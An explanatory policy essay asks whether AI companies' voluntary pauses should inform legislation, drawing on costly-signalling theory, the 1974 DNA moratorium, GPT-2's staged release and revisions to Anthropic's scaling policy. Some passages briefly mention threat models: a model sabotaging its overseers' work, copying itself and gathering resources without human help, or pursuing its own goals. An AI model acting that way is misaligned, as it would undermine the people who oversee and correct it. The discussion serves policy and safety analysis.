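# Should AI developers' own decisions to pause or hold back models guide public policy?

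## What developer restraint is and how it could inform policy

AI companies sometimes delay training a model, withhold a finished one, or release it only to selected customers, citing safety. In late 2026 the US Congress had to decide how much weight to give such choices. On 25 November four senators demanded action after reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, feared their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. Five days later Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model and asked for legislation.

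The senators disagreed about what those fears justified. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes Mark Kelly of Arizona asking for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, and Bernie Sanders of Vermont asking for a halt to advanced AI development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

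Developer restraint is a developer's own decision to delay training a frontier model, withhold it, or limit its release or internal use, for stated safety reasons. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The reasons are described as "stated" because outsiders hear the announcement but seldom see the findings behind it.

### Four kinds of restraint

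Newspapers call several different decisions a "pause", and they stop different things.

While a company delays training a more capable model, nobody can steal that model, misuse it or lose control of it. Anthropic's postponement of its next model to January is an example, a delay of six weeks according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But the company's existing models stay in service, and its rivals carry on. The company may also delay only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Meanwhile, it can keep improving older models through reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can also use the time to buy chips and refine its methods, then train a stronger model than it would have on the original date. The value of a delay therefore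 depends on what happens during it. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slower progress in capabilities would give risk prevention time to keep up.

Withholding a release is different, because the model already exists. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also did this in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models. Withholding a model keeps it from outsiders who might use it to break into computer systems or design a weapon. It doesn't prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, or stop the company's own staff from using the model every day, including to build its successor.

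In a restricted release, a developer gives a model to selected users instead of the public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a developer's account of a model's abilities and tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release generally because of its skill at cyberattacks. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that Anthropic gave access to chosen technology partners so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. Restricting a release gives defenders time, but it cannot keep other developers from reaching the same capabilities, and every partner adds another place from which access might leak.

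Limits on internal deployment restrict how a company itself uses a model, such as whether the model may run experiments, change code without review, or work on training the next model. They address dangers that remain even when the public has no access to the model, such as the model sabotaging its overseers' work or AI research speeding up until people can no longer follow it. They do not make the weights harder to steal unless the company also tightens its security. They are also the hardest form of restraint to observe, because customers notice when a product isn't released but not when a model loses permission to edit the company's code.

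A company can practise one kind of restraint while doing the opposite of another. It might keep a model from the public for months while using it as much as it can to build the next one, which would limit users' access but perhaps speed up everything else the company does.

### What "a basis for policy" can mean

People who think these decisions should guide policy may hold any of four positions, and much of the disagreement comes from treating the four as one.

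The most modest way restraint could inform policy is as evidence of risk. A developer knows things about its models that no legislator knows, and a decision to give up time or sales may reveal some of them. Lawmakers would revise their estimate of the risk and then decide what policy, if any, it warrants.

A developer's restraint could also trigger government action. A law might require a company that halts a training run over a dangerous finding to report it within days, or require an agency to then inspect. In September 2026 senators were negotiating powers that could serve this purpose, although none were tied to a company's own pause. They would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026) and let the government block models it considered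 unsafe (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Developer restraint could also supply a template for rules, with the law copying what careful companies already do. Since September 2023 developers have been publishing safety frameworks, policies that state which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and twelve had done so when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers his own company, Anthropic, as an example. He sets out five principles for legislation and presents Anthropic's recent voluntary actions as first steps towards following them. The advantage of a template is that a company has already tested whether the rule works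 in practice. The danger is that a leading company drafts a law that it already satisfies and its smaller competitors do not. Amodei acknowledged in his earlier essay that critics accuse Anthropic of this, which they call regulatory capture.

In *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. It judged them a net benefit and worth encouraging, but found them underspecified and not conservative enough, and concluded that unilateral commitments by private companies "cannot replace public policy". FAS thus rejects the boldest position on restraint, which is that legislators need not make companies hold back because responsible ones will do so when they need to.

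Policymakers can treat a developer's pause as evidence of risk without treating it as a substitute for regulation. If an airline grounds its own aircraft over a suspected fault, the regulator has good reason to inspect every aircraft of that type, but not to let airlines decide for themselves which aircraft are fit to fly. A regulator that acts on the grounding only has to believe that the airline knows something about the fault, while doing without the regulator would mean trusting every airline to ground its aircraft whenever it should, even when that ruins its quarterly results.

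Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He then asks why the industry should police itself, given that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's record gives him some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into decisions by circumstances in ways that are hard to see from outside. Lawmakers can still learn a good deal when a company with such a record pauses, but the record is far too uneven to substitute for a statute. Amodei himself wants legislation in addition to existing liability law.

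### Costly signals and cheap talk

The evidence position rests on the idea that a pause is a more credible alarm than a public warning. AI companies issue warnings all the time. Economists call such statements cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing by making them, so a speaker who does not believe them can make them just as easily. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* contrasts the two firms' warnings with their actions in the same months, when they were releasing more capable models and preparing to list on the stock market. A company that gives up revenue or its lead is harder to dismiss, and investors, rivals and legislators have to ask what it found.

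If a company explains a pause only by saying that its safeguards are inadequate, people have to guess whether it saw something frightening or had some other reason to stop. Specific findings that other specialists can examine would persuade far more people, and would remain available after the pause ended.

A costly signal, the opposite of cheap talk, is an action that is informative because it would be more costly for someone who did not mean it than for someone who did. Burning a million dollars shows little if a bluffer would burn it as readily as an honest person. The theory comes from economics and the study of international crises, where governments try to work out whether a rival's threat is a bluff. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts costly signals into four types by whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on the sender keeping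 its word. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI, and the examples below follow theirs.

| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test models before release |
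| Sunk costs | Now | No: the money is gone either way | Building large facilities for testing models |
| Instalment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No: it pays either way | Submitting AI systems to continuing verification |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: it recovers some of the cost by following through | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Published safety frameworks commit a company publicly to stop if its models reach certain capabilities. The commitment has little effect on the company unless it goes ahead anyway, which damages its reputation. How well this works depends on how much breaking the promise would hurt the company, and the harm can be small. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil-liberties group, cited a press report that Google had broken a 2023 commitment to publish reports on all its significant new public models.

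Money spent on a testing laboratory, by contrast, cannot be recovered. Spending it shows some seriousness but puts little pressure on what the company does next. The cost of making models interpretable is an example of a reducible cost, because a company may earn back what it spent on understanding its systems if it goes on to sell dependable ones. The early spending makes it cheaper for the company to do what it promised.

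A pause is mostly an instalment cost, because a company that holds a model back forgoes revenue for as long as it waits, as Anthropic did when it released its first chatbot, Claude, late. Quek's distinction between irrevocable instalments and those the sender can stop paying is important for lawmakers. He argues that the second kind may need a tied-hands commitment to support it. An announced pause is usually of this kind. The company has given up almost nothing on the day of the announcement and can resume whenever it likes, so the signal gains strength only as the weeks go by or as something outside the company (a contract, an auditor, a law) makes resuming early expensive.

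The size of the cost also matters, though its effect may not grow steadily. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to read about an invented territorial dispute in which one country threatened another with war. Each participant learned that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then rated how likely the country was to carry it out. For tied hands, sunk costs and instalment costs, a low cost made the threat no more believable than no cost, while a high cost made it clearly more believable. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were low. Legislators judging a company may reason differently from members of the public reading about imaginary countries. Still, the finding is a reason not to expect much from a token delay.

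The size of the cost is itself hard to judge. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that commercial actors may see costs differently from governments. A six-week delay looks costly if the model was ready for training and customers were waiting, but not if the chips were going to arrive late anyway, and outsiders usually cannot tell which was the case. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) offers a related test, which is how "fakeable" a signal is, meaning how hard it would be to send the signal without doing the thing it stands for. By that test, a company can easily fake moving a launch date it had never made public, but not withdrawing a product that customers already pay for.

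A developer's past restraint can become a poor guide to its future behaviour, even if that restraint was honest and expensive. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States might convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identify two obstacles. The "power shift problem" is that behaviour under today's constraints may reveal little about behaviour once the gains from breaking a promise have become enormous. The "type shift problem" is that the people in charge change, or change their minds. Both problems apply readily to companies. A start-up that once held back a chatbot had less to lose then than it does now that it has public shareholders and a far larger potential market, and its next chief executive may not share the founder's worries.

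### How far a pause should change a lawmaker's estimate

A small calculation shows what all this does to the evidence. The numbers are invented, and only the way they interact matters.

Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's new model poses a serious hazard. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be hazardous and 900 safe. If the company pauses 60% of the hazardous models and, out of excess caution, 10% of the safe ones, it pauses 60 hazardous models and 90 safe ones. Since 60 of the 150 paused models are hazardous, the lawmaker should raise the estimate from 10% to 40% on hearing of a pause.

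A company may also pause for commercial reasons, perhaps because it is short of computing power, wants to look responsible before a share sale, or is running out of money. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were spending heavily, could be the real reason for a slowdown. If such motives lead the company to pause in 40% of the safe cases, 60 of its pauses still involve hazardous models, but 360 now involve safe ones. Only about 14% of the paused models (60 of 420) are then hazardous. The announcement might be word for word the same, but it now moves the estimate by four percentage points instead of thirty. This can happen without anyone lying, because a company can sincerely worry about a model and also find the delay convenient.

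A third company is racing its competitors and pauses in only 20% of the hazardous cases and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them hazardous, it would announce no pause for 80 hazardous models and 810 safe ones. When the company announces no pause, the chance that a model is hazardous is 80 out of 890, or about 9%, hardly lower than the 10% the lawmaker started with.

| Invented company | Pauses if hazardous | Pauses if safe | Chance of hazard after a pause | Chance of hazard after no pause |
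|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 10% | 40% | about 5% |
| Commercially motivated | 60% | 40% | about 14% | about 7% |
| Racing | 20% | 10% | about 18% | about 9% |

The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is easiest to follow in odds. The starting odds of a hazard are 1 to 9. A pause multiplies those odds by the rate of pausing in hazardous cases divided by the rate in safe cases. For the careful company, that is 60 divided by 10, or 6, which turns 1 to 9 into 6 to 9, the same 40% probability as before. Silence multiplies the starting odds by the rate of *not* pausing in hazardous cases divided by the rate of not pausing in safe ones. For the racing company, that is 80 divided by 90, which lowers the probability of a hazard only from 10% to about 9%.

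When a company is reluctant to pause, a pause can be strong evidence of danger even though the lack of one is poor evidence of safety. Suppose 10% of cases are hazardous, and the company pauses in 20% of those but only 1% of safe ones. If it pauses, the chance of a hazard rises from 10% to about 69%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 8%.

That asymmetry does not always hold. In the table, silence from the careful company halves the estimated risk. Silence becomes uninformative when companies often proceed despite a hazard or never test for one, and there is reason to expect both under competition. CDT points out that more capable models may bring in more revenue, which would make any delay more costly and could strengthen the incentive to back out of earlier transparency commitments. If so, silence is least informative about the most capable models, which lawmakers most need to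 know about. A pause at one company should also raise concern about similar models at other companies that have announced nothing.

Two pauses are better evidence than one, but only if the companies decided independently. If two careful companies in the example each paused because of their own findings, the estimate would rise to 80%. If the second paused because the first had, or because both faced the same political pressure in the same month, the second pause would add little evidence.

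How a lawmaker should use any of these figures depends on the remedy. A 40% chance of a serious hazard means the model is still more likely safe than not, so it is a weak reason for an indefinite ban but a very good reason to send in inspectors. An inspection imposes little burden if the alarm is false, and inspectors may be able to find out whether the hazard is real.

However, the choice of remedy also affects the evidence available to regulators. If every announced pause led to an investigation or an open-ended prohibition, companies would learn to pause less often, or to pause quietly and blame the supply of chips. A smaller share of hazardous cases would then lead to announced pauses, so the absence of an announcement would be even less informative. A duty to report dangerous findings, whether or not the company pauses, would have the opposite effect if someone could check for concealment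 and the penalty for it were heavy, because companies with such findings would then have a strong reason to disclose them.

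## Three earlier pauses, from genetic engineering in 1974 to Claude in 2022

How much a pause should worry lawmakers depends partly on how often past alarms turned out to be right. It is too early to judge the pauses of 2026, but enough time has passed to judge older ones. The best known comes from biology, where scientists stopped some of their own experiments before anyone was harmed, and a government agency then turned their precautions into rules.

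### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. They usually put the product, called recombinant DNA, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies the added DNA each time it divides. This was convenient but worrying, because some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can pass genes to bacteria that cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference raised this risk with the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to lead a study group, according to *The DNA Dilemma* in *Invention and Technology*.

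In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group feared that cancer might become more common if such bacteria spread among people. They urged caution, but not a halt, for experiments with other animal DNA. They admitted that some worthwhile research would suffer and that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly anyone had tested the hazards.

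Two of the eleven signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had pioneered the splicing technique and had much to gain from using it. Many other scientists protested. Even so, laboratories everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Compliance was easier because few laboratories could yet do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody was selling a product made with the technique.

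The letter also set out how the halt could end. Berg's group asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to form a committee that would test the hazards, develop ways to contain them and write guidelines. The group also called for an international meeting early the next year. About 150 scientists and a few lawyers attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the halt with graded precautions, which required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria for riskier experiments. They kept a few experiments off limits.

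NIH published its guidelines in June 1976. They assigned experiments to four levels of laboratory security, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with airlocks, and for riskier work they also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. NIH enforced them without a new law by making compliance a condition of its grants and having universities set up committees to check what their researchers proposed. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the approval he needed.

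NIH could not compel companies that took none of its money to follow the guidelines, because they had no grant to lose, though companies generally said they would comply. Boyer himself had co-founded one such company, Genentech, two months before the guidelines appeared, and within a few years it was making human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 Congress considered bills that would have bound private laboratories too, but passed none of them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass an ordinance that applied the NIH rules to every laboratory in the city. NIH later set up a voluntary scheme for companies. A government that tried to govern frontier AI through research grants would have the same problem to a much greater degree, since the leading developers run on private capital and sales.

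NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or required only ordinary precautions for them. By then it had some evidence about the risks. Specialists in infectious disease who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH scientists also tested the fear about tumour viruses. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice either escaped infection or were infected far less readily than by the virus itself.

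No known epidemic has come from the kinds of experiment that Berg's group deferred. Containment may be part of the reason, but the test results and the decades of lightly regulated work since suggest that the original danger was small. The pause was still defensible, because it lasted only about seven months, though some experiments waited longer for suitable bacteria, and it led to tests that could show whether the fear was justified. A lawmaker in 1974 would have been right to treat the letter as a reason to pay for those tests, but not as proof of a hazard.

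The more lasting criticism is that scientists framed the question themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, and that they were making public policy in private. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. That left laboratory safety, on which molecular biologists were the natural experts, and most of the people in the room wanted to resume the work. Their technical judgement held up well, but by discussing only how to contain the experiments, they tacitly decided that the experiments should go ahead.

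### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI was still a small non-profit laboratory when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose on almost any subject. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, this was the first known case of a major research group citing safety as a reason to keep AI work secret.

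OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In May it settled on a staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each before publishing the next. A version's size is its number of parameters, or weights.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the newly released version | Share of the full model | What OpenAI published with it |
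|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | About a quarter | Samples of text from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | About half | A first report, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | All of it | A final report and a detector |

The nine months produced measurements, which most earlier warnings about AI had not. The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), collected work by OpenAI and four outside institutions that had early access to the model. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article and let it write the rest. They picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts and showed them to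 readers. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest versions the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to the real article.

Kreps and McCain then repeated the test without the hand-picking, which is closer to how someone would run a large spam operation. Readers rated the credibility of the three versions, from smallest to largest, at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of ten. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. OpenAI cited the small gap between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is sensible but limited, because it compares the full model only with the version OpenAI had released three months earlier. A developer that judges each version only against the previous one can miss a danger that grows in small steps.

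The results on detecting machine-written text were less reassuring. OpenAI's first, simple detector was 88% accurate on text from the smallest version of the model but only 74% accurate on text from the largest, where guessing would have scored 50%. A better detector reached about 95% on the full model. OpenAI considered that too low to rely on alone, and had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. When few posts are machine-written, a detector that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 online posts come from a machine, and that the detector is right about 95% of posts of either kind. It catches 95 of the machine's posts but also flags 495 that people wrote, so about five flags in six are false. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be false.

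OpenAI also looked for actual misuse and found very little. People on public forums had discussed it, but they showed little technical skill, the talk had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI saw no one write code for it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies did show that misuse was possible. They trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and the copies then wrote consistent propaganda for each cause. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals could have been misusing GPT-2 undetected. Also, nobody had published a full-sized version until August, so the would-be abusers on those forums had only smaller ones. Their inactivity could not show how people would use the full model.

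Withholding GPT-2 did little to stop others from building a copy, as Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, had foreseen. The day after the announcement, his *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) estimated that a copy would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and by the end of the month students at Brown University had published a full-sized copy. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the computing cost at about $50,000 and noted that two master's students new to language modelling could do the work.

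Many researchers had disliked the decision from the start. François Chollet, who created a widely used programming library for AI, called it a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI had let journalists try the model while refusing researchers the code. Anima Anandkumar of the chip-maker Nvidia argued that secrecy hurt students and academics with few resources and would hardly hinder malicious users. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that the decision delayed work on countermeasures more than it delayed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the kind of text they produce.

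OpenAI's defenders cared less about GPT-2 itself than about the precedent it might set. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create them. The precedent seems to have had some effect. The Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face also held back larger models. According to a CSET review of the year, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his own replica in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to its staff and other researchers. He still doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous, and his copy turned out to be weaker than the small version already public. He changed his mind because he thought researchers should be able to delay a release without ridicule before something truly dangerous came along.

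It is hard to prove whether OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity, and lawmakers do not need to know. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so withholding the model lost it some goodwill but drew a great deal of attention. The decision is therefore weak evidence that the model was dangerous. The experiments on credibility and detection were better evidence because others could check them.

Clark, who had by then co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the episode in *Import AI 375* in June 2024. He concluded that every misuse OpenAI listed had occurred, but mostly years later, with much better models, and with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use, producing low-grade text to make money online, was not on OpenAI's list. He thought that OpenAI should have run more experiments to support its warnings, and suspected that its secrecy had provoked some of the replications. He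 also calculated that the cost of training such a model had fallen from perhaps $100,000 to $500 in five years. A model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train will take others longer to replicate than GPT-2 did, but withholding it still only delays them.

GPT-2 did not lead to any law. OpenAI had urged governments to monitor AI's capabilities and effects more systematically, the only recommendation that Clark still fully endorsed in 2024. He had grown wary of licensing and other strong powers because governments seldom give power back. Other researchers tried to make staged release less dependent on the developer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral board or federal auditors should decide who gets early access to a model. Auditors chosen by the developer might soften their findings for fear of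 losing that access.

### Claude and the race that happened anyway

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic explained that month that it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities, and that the gap between Claude and the best public models had since narrowed.

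This explanation is about competition. Anthropic did not say it had found Claude dangerous, and a rival's progress was enough to end the delay. A lawmaker who knew about the delay in 2022 could have learned something about Anthropic's attitude to racing other developers, but very little about the dangers of chatbots.

In *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET paper on costly signals, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argued that Anthropic lost business over time by waiting to release Claude until another company had a comparable product, and that this showed its willingness to avoid the hasty corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off. They were less impressed by OpenAI, which had published a candid account of the risks of GPT-4, its next major model, because they thought the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the message.

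Anthropic's sacrifice in delaying Claude looks large in hindsight, since ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in about two months. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it could have served that many users in 2022, or whether the public would have taken to Claude in the same way. The delay also became useful as a signal only afterwards, when the company could describe it, because few people knew Claude existed during the months when Anthropic was giving up the most.

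Helen Toner, one of the paper's authors, worked at CSET and also sat on the board of OpenAI, which fared worse in the comparison. After the paper appeared in October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her in an email. He wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to a *New York Times* report that Futurism summarised. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director, told Axios (2023) that the authors had looked mainly at governments.

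The *Times* found that Altman then tried to remove Toner from the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a *New Yorker* account that he played directors off against one another to do it. In November, Toner and three other directors dismissed him, but he returned within five days, after many employees threatened to leave.

There is little evidence that this was a fight over safety or that the paper caused it. The board had been quarrelling for more than a year, including over whom to appoint to its empty seats, according to the *Times* report excerpted in Willison (2023). After she resigned, Toner wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023), and in 2024 she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). But if Altman thought, as the email suggests, that a think-tank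 paper praising a rival's caution could hurt OpenAI with a regulator, then a reputation for restraint had commercial value, and companies had a motive to cultivate one.

The delay did not prevent a race. OpenAI needed nothing from Anthropic to build ChatGPT, which ran on a model that OpenAI's business customers were already using. Reporters for *The Atlantic* later wrote that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and hurried to release theirs first. If so, keeping Claude private did not remove the competitive pressure that releasing it would have created. Google and Microsoft announced their own chatbots in February 2023.

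Anthropic also asked nothing of its competitors in 2022. Berg's group had published its terms in 1974 and invited every laboratory to accept them, when most of those laboratories relied on the same few public funders. Anthropic's rivals had no common funder, and they had a large new market to win.

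## Anthropic's promise to pause and how it was rewritten

When Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, it had no published rule for when or how long to hold back a model. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle (Anthropic, 2023). No developer had issued a safety framework of this kind before. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, calls the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Twenty-nine months after publishing the policy, Anthropic replaced that promise with one that depends on what its competitors do.

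### What would have triggered a pause

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on US biosafety levels, which are graded laboratory rules much like those NIH issued in 1976. The highest biosafety levels cover microbes that already exist, but Anthropic had to write rules for systems nobody had built, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it".

ASL-1 covered systems that clearly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, in ASL-2. Claude 2 could provide some dangerous information, but people could find most of it with a search engine, and the rest was too unreliable to help anyone build a weapon.

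A model would reach ASL-3 if it made deliberate mass harm substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model further, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and even a foreign state could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, could use the model, leading experts had to try and fail to get seriously harmful help from it, spending dozens of hours on each dangerous subject.

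Anthropic would test for the next level every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better methods) had grown fourfold. It meant the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. Suppose the warning sign appears at 100 units and the danger begins at about 600. If a model shows no warning at 99 units, the next test comes by 396, which leaves some room to stop. The scheme depends on danger growing predictably with compute, so that the company knows how wide the gap is.

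If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it would write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

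Anthropic would have made each of these decisions itself. Its staff designed and ran the tests. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy and reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. The chief executive and the head of security would help decide whether to delete a model that had exceeded the policy's limits. Outsiders could not order a pause or prevent the company from ending one.

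Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. But its board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, and in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a catastrophe, the company might loosen its restrictions substantially in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition was not supposed to justify this. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did "not mean it is acceptable for ours" to pose the same risk.

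### Narrower promises in 2024 and 2025

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four shortfalls. One was minor, a round of tests that finished three days late. Others were more serious, because a weak test can miss a capability that should trigger a pause. Anthropic acknowledged that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one subject had not been designed to establish the sixfold gap. The company judged that the shortfalls had posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed better compliance tracking and a more flexible policy.

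Version 2.0, in October 2024, gave Anthropic that flexibility. Anthropic dropped the sixfold gap because it could not confidently predict one, and it doubled the longest interval between tests to six months. Instead of running tests fixed in advance, staff would now argue that a model was still far enough from a threshold. The ability to self-replicate no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically, but a new threshold covered models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the central promise, still describing itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used the same words. But by then Anthropic had added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

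In March 2025, just before ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each safety level before building models that belonged to the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. It added some higher thresholds in the same revision, but nearly a year later it still described its higher safety levels as largely undefined.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It first put ASL-3 safeguards into use that month. Anthropic argued that people trying to make weapons were more likely to get dangerous help by getting around a public model's safeguards than by recruiting one of the few employees who could steal the weights. That may well be right, but a company about to miss its own security standard would have made the same change.

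On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the next threshold, which was for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published version 3 of the policy two weeks after this report.

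### The promise after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will carry out some of its own plans whatever its rivals do, such as keeping or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. For the most capable models, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

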